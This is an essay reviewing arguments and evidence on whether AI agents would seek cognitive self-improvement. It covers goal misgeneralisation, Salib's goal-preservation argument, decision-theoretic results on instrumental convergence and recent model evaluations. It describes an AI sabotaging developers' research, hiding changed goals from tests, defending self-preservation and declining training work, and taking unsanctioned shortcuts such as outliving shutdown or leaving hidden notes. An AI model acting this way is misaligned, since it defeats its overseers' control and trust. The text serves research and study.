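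This is called goal misgeneralization. An AI learns to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, and keeps pursuing it even when it no longer leads to reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

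Human beings may be another example. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want food, sex and other things that tended to lead to descendants. Salib asks how many of us would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for descendants who were 20 per cent more fertile.

He then applies this to the paperclip AI. Suppose it learned to make paperclips by bending metal, and so came to value bending metal for its own sake. A more capable version trained with the same formula might discover that casting works better, and come to value casting instead. This version would make more paperclips than the original, but the original never cared about paperclips as such. The original also couldn't easily train its successor to value bending, because its own goals are spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

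This is a good reason for an AI to be wary of retraining itself, but a weaker reason to keep all its present motives. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, and will correct whatever they regard as flaws. For example, an AI with a drive like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of information. An AI whose drives conflict has to settle the conflict, and some changes to what it wants may be improvements by its own standards. Salib's argument applies to changes that an AI would not endorse beforehand.

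### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on when it becomes able to do so, to recognise the risk, and to control the improved version's goals. Salib considers all six orders in which these three abilities could appear.

| First | Second | Third | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | Recognise risk | Control goals | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
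| Improve | Control goals | Recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise risk | Improve | Control goals | Waits until it can control goals | Low |
| Recognise risk | Control goals | Improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Control goals | Recognise risk | Improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Control goals | Improve | Recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

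He thinks the order in the third row is by far the most likely, because each ability is harder to acquire than the last. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs to know this and also be very good at machine learning. Controlling the result is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to make a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Similarly, most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, a few can build better AI, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it has the right goals.

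Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans would then have a chance to solve the problem of controlling AI's goals before AI did. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he acknowledged that an AI only slightly more capable than humans might solve the problem sooner than we could.

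Salib's claim that an AI must be able to recognise the risk before it can improve itself is the part of his ranking most open to doubt. An AI could try thousands of changes to its code and keep those that raised its test scores, without considering what it would want afterwards. Salib replies that trial and error is less reliable than deliberate research, and that such an AI would stop once it understood the danger, which ordinary people can grasp. Stopping would not help if the AI had already improved a great deal, and he rates the danger in this case as moderate or high.

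He also responds to people who think the orders in the last three rows are likely. In those orders, an AI learns to control goals before it can improve itself, which would mean that controlling goals is easier than building better AI. Humans can already build better AI, so they should soon be able to control its goals too. This is reassuring only if controlling goals is about equally hard for humans and AIs. An AI might find a way to preserve its own goals that doesn't help humans choose them.

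### Improvements that leave goals alone

An AI could avoid much of the risk by choosing improvements that hardly affect its goals, such as running the same program on faster hardware. Salib concedes that this would be relatively safe, but he thinks it would be limited and that humans might notice, since the AI might have to do something conspicuous, like building a chip factory. He adds that a large increase in speed could itself change what an agent wants. A simulated human brain running thousands of times faster would find ordinary conversation unbearably slow and would probably come to care about different things.

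The answer about the chip factory is weak, because an AI could rent more computers without building anything. Posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, Salib accepted that a modest increase in processor speed was less likely to change an AI's goals. He suggested limiting "self-improvement" in his argument to improvements that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in goals. He also thought the safer improvements were less likely to transform what an AI could do.

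This makes the argument easier to defend but narrower. It no longer applies to forms of cognitive enhancement such as gathering information, thinking for longer, writing better tools or buying a faster computer. Whether these would be enough to transform an AI's abilities is an empirical question. Information alone can matter a great deal, as it did to the agent that learned half the combination to the safe.

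An AI could also make exact copies of itself. A million copies could do far more work than one, and at first they would all have the same goals. But Salib points out that if each copy wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, the copies will compete for metal. He thinks such self-centred goals are likely, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere. He also notes that large organisations often act in ways that none of their members want.

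His own account of goal misgeneralization makes the first of these points less certain. An AI that has earned rewards by bending metal might come to value either bending metal itself or bent metal, whoever bends it. Copies with the second goal would have no reason to compete. An AI could also lower the risk by giving each copy one short task and then deleting it, which would leave little time for their goals to diverge.

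The AI could instead change itself a little at a time and keep a backup. In the original example, suppose it would quickly notice an unfaithful change and restore its old self, losing only 10. An unfaithful change would then leave it with 90 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. Salib answers that the altered AI would want to keep its new goals and so would refuse to restore the old ones. This is a serious objection if the altered AI controls the backup. If the original kept running and tested an altered copy before giving it any power, the original would decide whether to keep the change, though the copy might hide its new goals until the test was over.

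Some goals may also be easier to preserve than others. An AI that wants only paperclips could check that an improved version shares its goal more easily than one that wants people to flourish, so fear of losing its goals might restrain the kinder AI more than the dangerous one. Salib would reply that a simple formula in training does not produce a simple goal, as the paperclip AI that really values bending metal illustrates. That is plausible for AIs trained by current methods, but it would not apply to an AI whose designers had written its goal directly into a program it could read.

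### Proof and trust

An AI that could read its own program might try to prove that an improvement was safe before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this approach, which they called the "Löbian obstacle". They described it in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building agents very like itself, which approve of building others, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

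Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the act is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It therefore needs to prove the following for every act a:

If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

T cannot prove this in general, even though it looks trivial. The logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if T proves X, then X" for some statement X, then T also proves X. Let X be the statement that it is safe to blow up the factory, and suppose T proves that X is false. If T could also prove "if T proves X, then X", then by Löb's theorem it would prove X. T would then contradict itself, and its proofs would be worthless.

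The agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker formal system, but that successor could approve only one that relied on an even weaker system. Alternatively, the agent could check each of the successor's acts beforehand. But the successor would then be limited to acts that the agent could itself prove safe, which defeats much of the purpose of building it. A chess player who consults a stronger one has to trust his advice without being able to predict which move he will recommend.

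The obstacle affects agents that demand proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The agent in the threshold example needs to be only a little more than one-third confident that its improved self will be faithful. Proof becomes more attractive when an agent plans a very long series of changes. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its goals through a thousand rounds, it needs about a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping them in each round.

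Demski and colleagues took first steps towards a theory of trust for agents that use probabilities. They studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned about its present situation. In their simplest theorem, an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on its outward behaviour, because it could behave the same way without the modification.

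That agent does not really have to trust its later self, since it has already made every choice. A second theorem deals with an agent that makes decisions one at a time. This agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but not what they will be. The theorem requires strong assumptions, including that no modification changes more than one later choice. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as sketches.

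These theorems also leave out most of what makes improvement attractive. If only outward behaviour matters, an agent gains nothing from an algorithm that reaches the same decisions with less computing power. The theorems give conditions under which an agent would be content with its present way of making decisions, but not conditions under which it should trust a successor that reasons better than it does.

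### Competition and human developers

An AI that would rather not improve may still have reason to do so if other AIs are about to overtake it or its developers plan to replace it. Its future without improvement might then be worth 10 instead of 100. If an unfaithful self is worth 0, the threshold falls to 3 per cent. If an unfaithful self is worth −300, the threshold falls only from 67 to 52 per cent, so an AI that thought its altered self would be worse than any rival should still be cautious. AIs that do not mind losing their goals would not hesitate, and might get ahead of those that do mind.

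Salib argues that AIs could agree not to race, perhaps more easily than humans can. They might show one another their code to prove what they intend to do, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. The first AIs able to improve themselves would also be few. He suggests that they might also sabotage human research by putting bugs in code or faking disappointing results, both to avoid more dangerous AI and to avoid becoming obsolete. This is speculative, and it requires AIs that can secretly obstruct their developers but have not already used that ability to secure their own position.

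The larger difficulty is that developers decide whether to improve AI, and they train new models whatever the old ones might prefer. Salib recognised this in the interview, saying that the leading companies were deliberately building systems to help with AI research. In his paper, he warned that humans could waste the pause by raising AI above human ability themselves.

As of late 2026, there is no sign of the plateau he predicted. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and does a growing share of their research. The abilities on his list have so far appeared in the order he expected. In 2024, GPT-4 could explain the risk of self-improvement, but Salib judged that it was not yet very good at machine learning research. Later models are much better at it, and methods for controlling their goals are still imperfect.

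His prediction applies only if AIs have their way, so continued progress under human direction does not refute it. But that progress does show that the argument gives humans little protection while developers want to continue. It also casts some doubt on whether an AI that recognises the danger will act on it, since models that can explain why an AI should fear its own improvement also help to build their successors. A model may be able to explain the argument without having any lasting goal of its own to protect, in which case the argument gives it no reason to hold back. A later section covers what models do when they have a choice about such work, including the cases in which they refuse.

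## What can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown

Bostrom hoped to predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal. One way to test this idea is to imagine drawing an agent's goals at random and work out how likely the agent would be to seek cognitive enhancement. If it would do so under most of the goals we might draw, we have some reason to expect the same of an agent whose goals we don't know.

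### Two doors

Suppose two doors each have a prize behind them. An agent knows what the prizes are but not which door each is behind, and it gets the prize behind the door it opens. We don't know how much it wants either prize, so we draw a utility for each one independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If the agent has to guess, its expected utility is the average of the two utilities. If it can look behind the doors first, it gets the prize it prefers. Looking therefore raises its expected utility by half the difference between the two. An agent that values the prizes at 0.9 and 0.3 gains 0.3 by looking. Two randomly drawn utilities are almost never equal, so almost every agent gains something if looking has no downside.

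If looking lowers an agent's utility by c, the agent will look only if the utilities differ by more than 2c, which has probability (1 − 2c)². When c is 0.1, 64 per cent of agents will look, and when c is 0.25, only 25 per cent will. Knowing what is behind the doors would still be useful to nearly all agents, so the instrumental value claim holds throughout, but the pursuit claim fails for most of them once c is above about 0.15.

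These percentages depend on how we draw the utilities. Suppose each prize is instead worth either 0 or 1, with equal chance. Half the agents then don't care which prize they get, and the rest gain 0.5 by looking, so 50 per cent will look, whichever of the two penalties for looking applies. Agents also gain more by looking when there are more doors. With ten doors and ten prizes, and utilities again drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the average gain is 0.41, compared with 0.17 for two doors.

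### Random desires about everything

The example assumes that every agent minds looking to the same degree and otherwise cares only about the prizes. Gallow instead lets his superintelligence, Sia, have desires about anything that distinguishes one possible world from another, including what she does along the way. For example, if she wants to calculate the digits of π, she might also dislike taking a break from it. He draws a separate utility for each world, under three conditions. We expect the same utility for every world, a utility above this average is as likely as one equally far below it, and we learn nothing about how much Sia likes one world from how much she likes another.

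Under these conditions, Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. When there are three or more acts, she may still be more likely to choose some than others. If the utilities follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

Suppose Sia can take prize A, take prize B, or toss a coin to decide between prizes C and D. The coin toss is worth the average of two random utilities, which is less often extreme than a single random utility. The toss is therefore less likely than A or B to be the best of the three options, and also less likely to be the worst. Sia will take A and B about 35 per cent of the time each, and the coin toss about 30 per cent of the time.

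Gallow also shows that in a one-off choice between n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being best, which is 25 per cent for three acts. An act that left almost everything to chance would be worth almost exactly the average, whatever Sia wanted, so it would be best only when both other acts were below average, which happens about a quarter of the time. Since each of the three acts has at least a 25 per cent chance of being best, none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

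When Sia makes a series of choices, she is also biased towards options that leave her more choices later. Gallow imagines that she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are 100 prizes and we draw their utilities in the same way, she will take the first only if it is the best of all, so she has a 99 per cent chance of waiting. This is true whether she chooses a whole plan at the start or decides day by day. For a similar reason, she is more likely than not to preserve her desires in many simple cases. If changing them would commit her to one outcome and keeping them would let her choose between two others, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping them.

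An agent biased towards having more choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow gives the example of a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. She will probably play, because playing can lead to many more choices and, with random desires, she has no particular objection to dying.

He calls an act convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it is better than one in n, where n is the number of available acts. This standard is modest, since a 2 per cent chance would meet it if 100 acts were available. He still does not find that cognitive enhancement meets it in general. His reason is that enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because Sia cannot foresee which choices her enhanced self will make.

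### Unpredictable acts and predictable results

It can be easy to predict what an agent will achieve even when it is hard to predict what it will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give the example of a powerful chess program. Its opponent cannot predict the program's next move, because the program plays so much better, but can be very confident that the program will win.

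Likewise, in the two-door case, looking makes the agent's act less predictable and the result more predictable. An agent that plans to guess can decide now to open the left door, but it has no idea which prize it will get. If it plans to look first, it knows which prize it will get but not which door it will open. Whether looking leaves more to chance therefore depends on whether the agent cares about doors or prizes. If Sia had separate random desires about every sequence of chess moves, she could know that she would win and still have little idea how satisfied she would be.

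One critic of an early draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of his models included an act like enhancement, which puts an agent in a better position to act later. Gallow replied that his proofs covered every decision, not a particular model. The critic accepted this but argued that Gallow should ask whether the best plan is likely to begin with an enhancement, rather than compare one complete plan with another.

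Suppose an agent has ten days to turn a dial that starts at 0. It can turn the dial by at most one notch a day in either direction, or it can spend the first day improving its methods and then turn the dial by at most three notches a day. The agent can reach 21 positions (−10 to 10) without the improvement and 55 (−27 to 27) with it.

If the agent cares only about its final position, and we draw a utility for each of the 55 positions in the same way, it will need the improvement to reach its favourite 62 per cent of the time. In the other 38 per cent of cases, the improvement makes no difference. If the agent also has separate random desires about whether it improves itself, there are 76 possible outcomes, 55 of which require the improvement, so it will improve itself 72 per cent of the time. Gallow's result about pairs of plans still holds, because the agent is equally likely to prefer stopping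 at 3 without the improvement or stopping at 20 with it.

Gallow acknowledged that an early act that allows more choices later appears in more plans, which makes an agent more likely to choose it. But he thought such plans also tend to be less predictable, which makes an agent less likely to choose them, and he did not know which effect would be larger. In the case of the dial, the agent has complete control after improving, so only the number of plans matters. If the improvement instead made the dial stop at a random position, hardly any agent would choose it. The chance that a random agent will seek enhancement therefore depends on how well it can rely on its enhanced self, which was also the central question about goal preservation.

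### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the lotteries it can choose, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes and their probabilities. An agent that must guess between the two doors can choose only one lottery, a 50 per cent chance of each prize. If it looks, it can give either prize any probability it likes, by always taking A, always taking B, or using a random device such as a coin to choose between them.

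His assumptions about random goals are weaker than Gallow's. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes does not make a set of goals any more or less likely, that no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent does not value all outcomes equally. He does not assume that the utilities are independent. He also assumes that an agent that is indifferent between two options picks one at random.

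He then distinguishes three grades of convergence, which describe how strongly random agents favour one kind of situation over another.

| Grade | What a random agent does, whichever permitted method we use to draw its goals |
|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose the favoured situation as the alternative |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose the favoured situation |
| Absolute | It chooses the favoured situation with probability 1 |

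Tarsney proves that having more lotteries to choose from is strictly convergent if the larger set includes everything in the smaller one. An agent with the larger set can do whatever it could have done with the smaller one, so it never has a reason to prefer the smaller. For any additional lottery, the agent might also have utilities that make it better than everything in the smaller set. The larger set therefore has an advantage, though it may be very small.

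Convergence is absolute if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Every agent that cares about the outcomes can then raise the probability of something it likes by lowering the probability of something it likes less. It will also accept some loss or risk, though perhaps a tiny one, to get the larger set. Looking would no longer meet this condition if there were a third possible prize that the agent could not get through either door, because an agent that cared only about that prize would gain nothing from choosing between the other two.

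Tarsney notes that free information never removes a lottery from an agent's options, an observation closely related to Good's theorem. He extends the point to cognitive self-improvements that let an agent get more information from evidence it already has, such as a better method for reading a map. This covers a large part of cognitive enhancement, but he assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change, so his result does not apply to improvements that might alter an agent's goals.

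### Improvements that no general ranking can compare

Many real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing more about how a random agent's goals arose, we can't use any ranking of all possible situations to predict which one the agent is more likely to choose.

We can adapt his proof to an agent that can have only one of two improvements. There are three possible outcomes. The first improvement, "caution", would let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other two equally likely. The second, "focus", would let it give any one outcome a 60 per cent chance and the other two 20 per cent each.

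| Utilities of the three outcomes | With caution | With focus |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is happy with most outcomes prefers caution, because it mainly needs to avoid the bad one, while an agent that is hard to please prefers focus. Both improvements give the agent some influence over what happens, but we can't say which one more agents would choose without knowing how common each type of agent is. If we draw the utilities uniformly from 0 to 1, two thirds of agents choose caution. That prediction depends on how we draw the utilities as well as on the improvements.

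An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation could be better for any agent that maximises expected utility, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. This supports Bostrom's special case of an agent that could become the first superintelligence, if enhancement would lead to such power. An agent in a world of many strong rivals has more to lose by seeking power, perhaps including the chance of a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks we might learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in that world.

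### Which desires to allow

Gallow and Tarsney disagree mostly about which desires to allow, not about the mathematics. When Tarsney applies his theorem to information, he treats a prize as the same outcome whether or not the agent looked. Gallow counts it as two outcomes, which Sia might value very differently. The table shows how this changes the two-door example when looking is free and we draw each outcome's utility uniformly from 0 to 1.

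| What the agent cares about | Share of agents that look |
|---|---|
| Only the prize | Almost 100% |
| The prize, plus a like or dislike of looking worth up to 0.1 | 91% |
| Each combination of prize and whether it looked, independently | 71% |
| Each combination of prize, whether it looked and which door it opened, independently | 59% |

The 71 per cent in the third row comes from comparing the better of two random utilities with the average of two others. Tarsney uses a choice of this form to show why convergence is not always absolute. An agent might dislike looking so much that it would rather have either prize without looking than either prize after looking.

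Allowing more desires therefore weakens the prediction, but even in the last row most agents look. Tarsney gives a reason to expect this. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think it as likely to enjoy an act for its own sake as to dislike it, so the act's usefulness can still determine whether the agent does it.

Gallow has a good reason to let Sia care about anything, since real agents often care how they get what they want. The assumption that her desires are independent is harder to accept. It means that knowing how much Sia values a paperclip made after checking the wire gives us no information about how much she values the same paperclip made without checking. Hardly any goal that a person could describe works like this. People who want paperclips, digits of π, or a dry walk are indifferent to many other details. A draw that gave more weight to goals with this kind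 of indifference would produce results nearer the top of the table.

At the other extreme, Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to some regions of the universe. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions it cares about. Having more resources, which can include technology, never reduces its options. They conclude that the agent will generally take resources from the regions it is indifferent to whenever it gains more than it uses in doing so. They illustrate the general worry with Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, might consume the Earth to build computers that could search for proofs faster.

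Such an agent has a strong reason to acquire more computing power, but the model assumes that the agent cares about nothing it would destroy in doing so. In Gallow's model, the chance of drawing an agent that is completely indifferent to even one thing is zero. Real agents probably lie between these extremes, with strong preferences about some things, weak preferences about many others, and no preferences about most.

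### Whether the claim is true by definition

If "intelligence" simply means being good at achieving goals, it is no discovery that intelligence helps with most goals. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of roughly this kind in 2007. They measured an agent's intelligence by its success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

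Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Each environment includes its own rewards, so the sum covers different goals as well as surroundings. Each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight in the sum.

On this definition, a more intelligent agent necessarily does better on average, but it may do worse in a particular environment. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 1/2 and a complicated one with a weight of 1/4. Agent A scores 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complicated one, for a weighted total of 0.45. Agent B scores 0.4 and 0.9, for a weighted total of 0.425. Agent B is less intelligent by this measure, but it would do much better if the real world were the complicated environment.

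The weights matter because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search in 1997. Suppose a searcher can find out how good an option is only by trying it, and never tries the same option twice. Then all search methods do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning values to the options. A method that beats random guessing in some cases must do worse in others.

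Prediction has the same limit. Suppose Ann always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, and Bob always predicts that it will be different. Averaged over all possible sequences of wet and dry days, each is right half the time. If the weather stays the same on 70 per cent of days, Ann is right 70 per cent of the time and Bob 30 per cent. Ann's method is then better because of how weather behaves, which nobody could learn from a definition of intelligence.

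Whether skill at prediction and planning is useful therefore depends on the world, which must have patterns that an agent can discover and use. Our world plainly has such patterns, so the no-free-lunch theorems are not a serious objection to Omohundro or Bostrom. The theorems do rule out any proof that a particular way of thinking would be useful in every possible world. Bostrom's definition of intelligence also allows exceptions, since a prisoner who could predict everything but change nothing would count as highly intelligent but gain little from it.

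Tarsney responds to a similar charge about power, which Gallow illustrated with the usefulness of cost-free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his first theorems are elementary, but points out that they also imply that agents may accept some loss or risk for more options. They also explain what survival, information and resources have in common. This is a fair defence, since he defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose, not by its success at getting what it wants. Birthday candles add a few options, but far fewer than a large computer.

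### Why real goals are not random

Thorstad objects to a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, on the grounds that nobody chooses an agent's goals at random. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward for each state it visits. They show that a move that keeps more options open than another is at least as likely to be best under most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Being shut down leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most reassignments favour avoiding it.

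Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are also options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

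He also shows that the result depends on how we count states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours going there. So if the number of states were a good guide to what agents want, we could solve the problem of agents resisting shutdown by building Dreamland. Anyone who doubts that this would work has to admit that the number of states is a poor guide.

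We can change the dial example in the same way. Suppose an agent that has not improved itself can also set the dial's light to any of ten colours, but the improvement breaks the light. There are now 210 outcomes without the improvement and still 55 with it. If we draw a utility at random for each outcome, only 21 per cent of agents will improve themselves. But the light makes no difference to an agent that doesn't care about colours, so the calculation is only as good as our reasons for thinking that an agent might care about the things we count.

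Defenders of the argument can answer that the random draw represents our ignorance of an agent's goals, not how agents are made. Tarsney takes this view, and says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random. On this reading, the draw gives a starting prediction, which we should revise as we learn more about the agent.

*Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current methods could give a superintelligence an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or shape. It compares such agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel at some point. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the argument's limits, because a driver with half a tank who is going to the next village has no reason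 to stop for fuel.

Thorstad thinks training greatly narrows the range of goals. He argues that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are much less likely to learn strange goals than simple agents like the key collector. This matters most for his main target, the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Like his point about robbing a bank, it matters less for modest kinds of enhancement, because even an agent with an ordinary goal, such as helping an old lady across the street, needs to know whether a car is coming.

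Training might even make such enhancement easier to predict than it would be if the agent's goals were drawn at random. Developers usually reward an agent for results, so it is more likely to care about results than to prefer ignorance. But they can also train it to avoid particular means, such as rewriting its own code or taking computing power without permission. For drastic kinds of enhancement, what an agent has learned from training may therefore predict its behavior better than any calculation about random goals.

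*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that language models have no goals of their own, but take their aims from users' prompts and absorb human values from the text they learn from. It also argues that the real world has too many interacting variables for any physical computer to work out a realistic utility function, and that this rules out the convergence of instrumental goals. The point about computation is right about perfect maximisers, but it doesn't show that instrumental goals fail to converge. An agent doesn't need a complete utility function to see that it would be better to look behind the doors. An agent that can't work out everything that matters also has more to gain from better reasoning.

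The choices an agent faces are not random either. Gallow says he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over Sia's desires but not over the decisions she might face. Sharadin's point that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act therefore matters for prediction. In the two-door example, the agent can only look or guess. Suppose it could instead do one of ten other activities, each with a random utility drawn in the same way as the prizes. Even with no penalty for looking, the agent would choose the doors only one time in six.

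## Whether existing AI systems seek to improve their own abilities

The claim that agents pursue cognitive enhancement is about what they choose, so the best evidence for it would be a system that improved itself without being instructed to, because the improvement would help it reach a goal. Most of the evidence people cite is weaker. A system may be good at AI research because its developers trained it for that work. It may say it wants more computing power but never try to get it. It may refuse to help with its own training for reasons unrelated to protecting its goals.

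Nearly every observation also has several possible explanations. The system may be imitating what people have written about ambitious humans and machines. It may be following its instructions too literally. Its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks and left it with a habit of using whatever helps. Or it may be working out what would help it achieve its goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom described.

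### AI research under instruction

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently found (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them for a new "post-training" technique, a way to train a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text. The human method, which neither model had seen, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

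Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but neither model matched its score. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with new ones.

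*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper. In both cases, the agents did all the engineering without help, but that paper's authors rejected the result. Agents do better on narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it, and the leading companies differ on how much it has sped research up. Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. A month later, in November 2026, the head of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment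 for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is compatible with humans remaining involved.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger effect at another company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

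These findings matter for whether AI systems will speed up AI progress, but none of them is evidence that the systems want to improve themselves. Epoch AI told its models to look for a better training method, and the companies assign research to their systems as they assign other work. The research also doesn't change the model that helps with it, because developers use the results to train a different model. The results would look much the same whether or not the model wanted a more capable successor.

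### What models say they want

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write many statements, then asked other models whether they would say the same things. One set of statements was about cognitive enhancement, and others were about acquiring computing power and data. Larger models' answers expressed more desire for some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and keeping their present goals.

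This was weak evidence even then, and the models are now obsolete. The larger models were also more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, so their answers depended partly on who seemed to be asking. Larger models are also better at imitating the text they learned from, which includes a lot of writing about machines that seek power. And a model didn't have to give anything up to agree with a statement.

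Newer models have made different remarks about their own training. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked models to help with research on AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes replied that they should not be involved in training themselves, and that such work needed human approval and oversight. At other times they defended a model's tendency to preserve itself as valid in certain circumstances. Neither remark is a request for more intelligence, data or computing power. The models made these remarks while declining work, so we cannot compare them with the answers to the 2022 questionnaire.

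Companies now train their models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's statement that it doesn't want more computing power is no better as evidence than a statement that it does. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models wrote no better when a prize would fund an outcome they ranked highly. A similar competition would be a more useful test than asking models what they want. Researchers could promise a model more computing power for its later work if its entry won, and compare that entry with one written for a prize the model ranked low. If the first entry were no better, the model's stated wish for computing power would be little evidence of what it would do to get it.

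### Shortcuts that nobody asked for

Tests of unprompted behaviour are more informative. The largest recent one, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the prompt did not mention. The agent could discover both by reading the files and trying the tools. The researchers recorded what each agent did and did not rely on its account of its reasoning.

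Three of the shortcuts resemble behavior that Bostrom or Omohundro might have predicted. In one task, the agent could run a training job on a more powerful account than the one assigned to it. In another, it could leave hidden notes for its future sessions. In a third, it could keep its virtual machine running after the scheduled end to finish some analyses. The other shortcuts included moving another team's budget and overriding a maintenance pause.

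The researchers ran every task in eight versions, which differed in whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it was useful, and what else the agent could do. They ran each version three times for each model, making 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure available | 4 | 1.9% |
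| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with a vaguely worded rule | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success critical, with the agent's existence at stake | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
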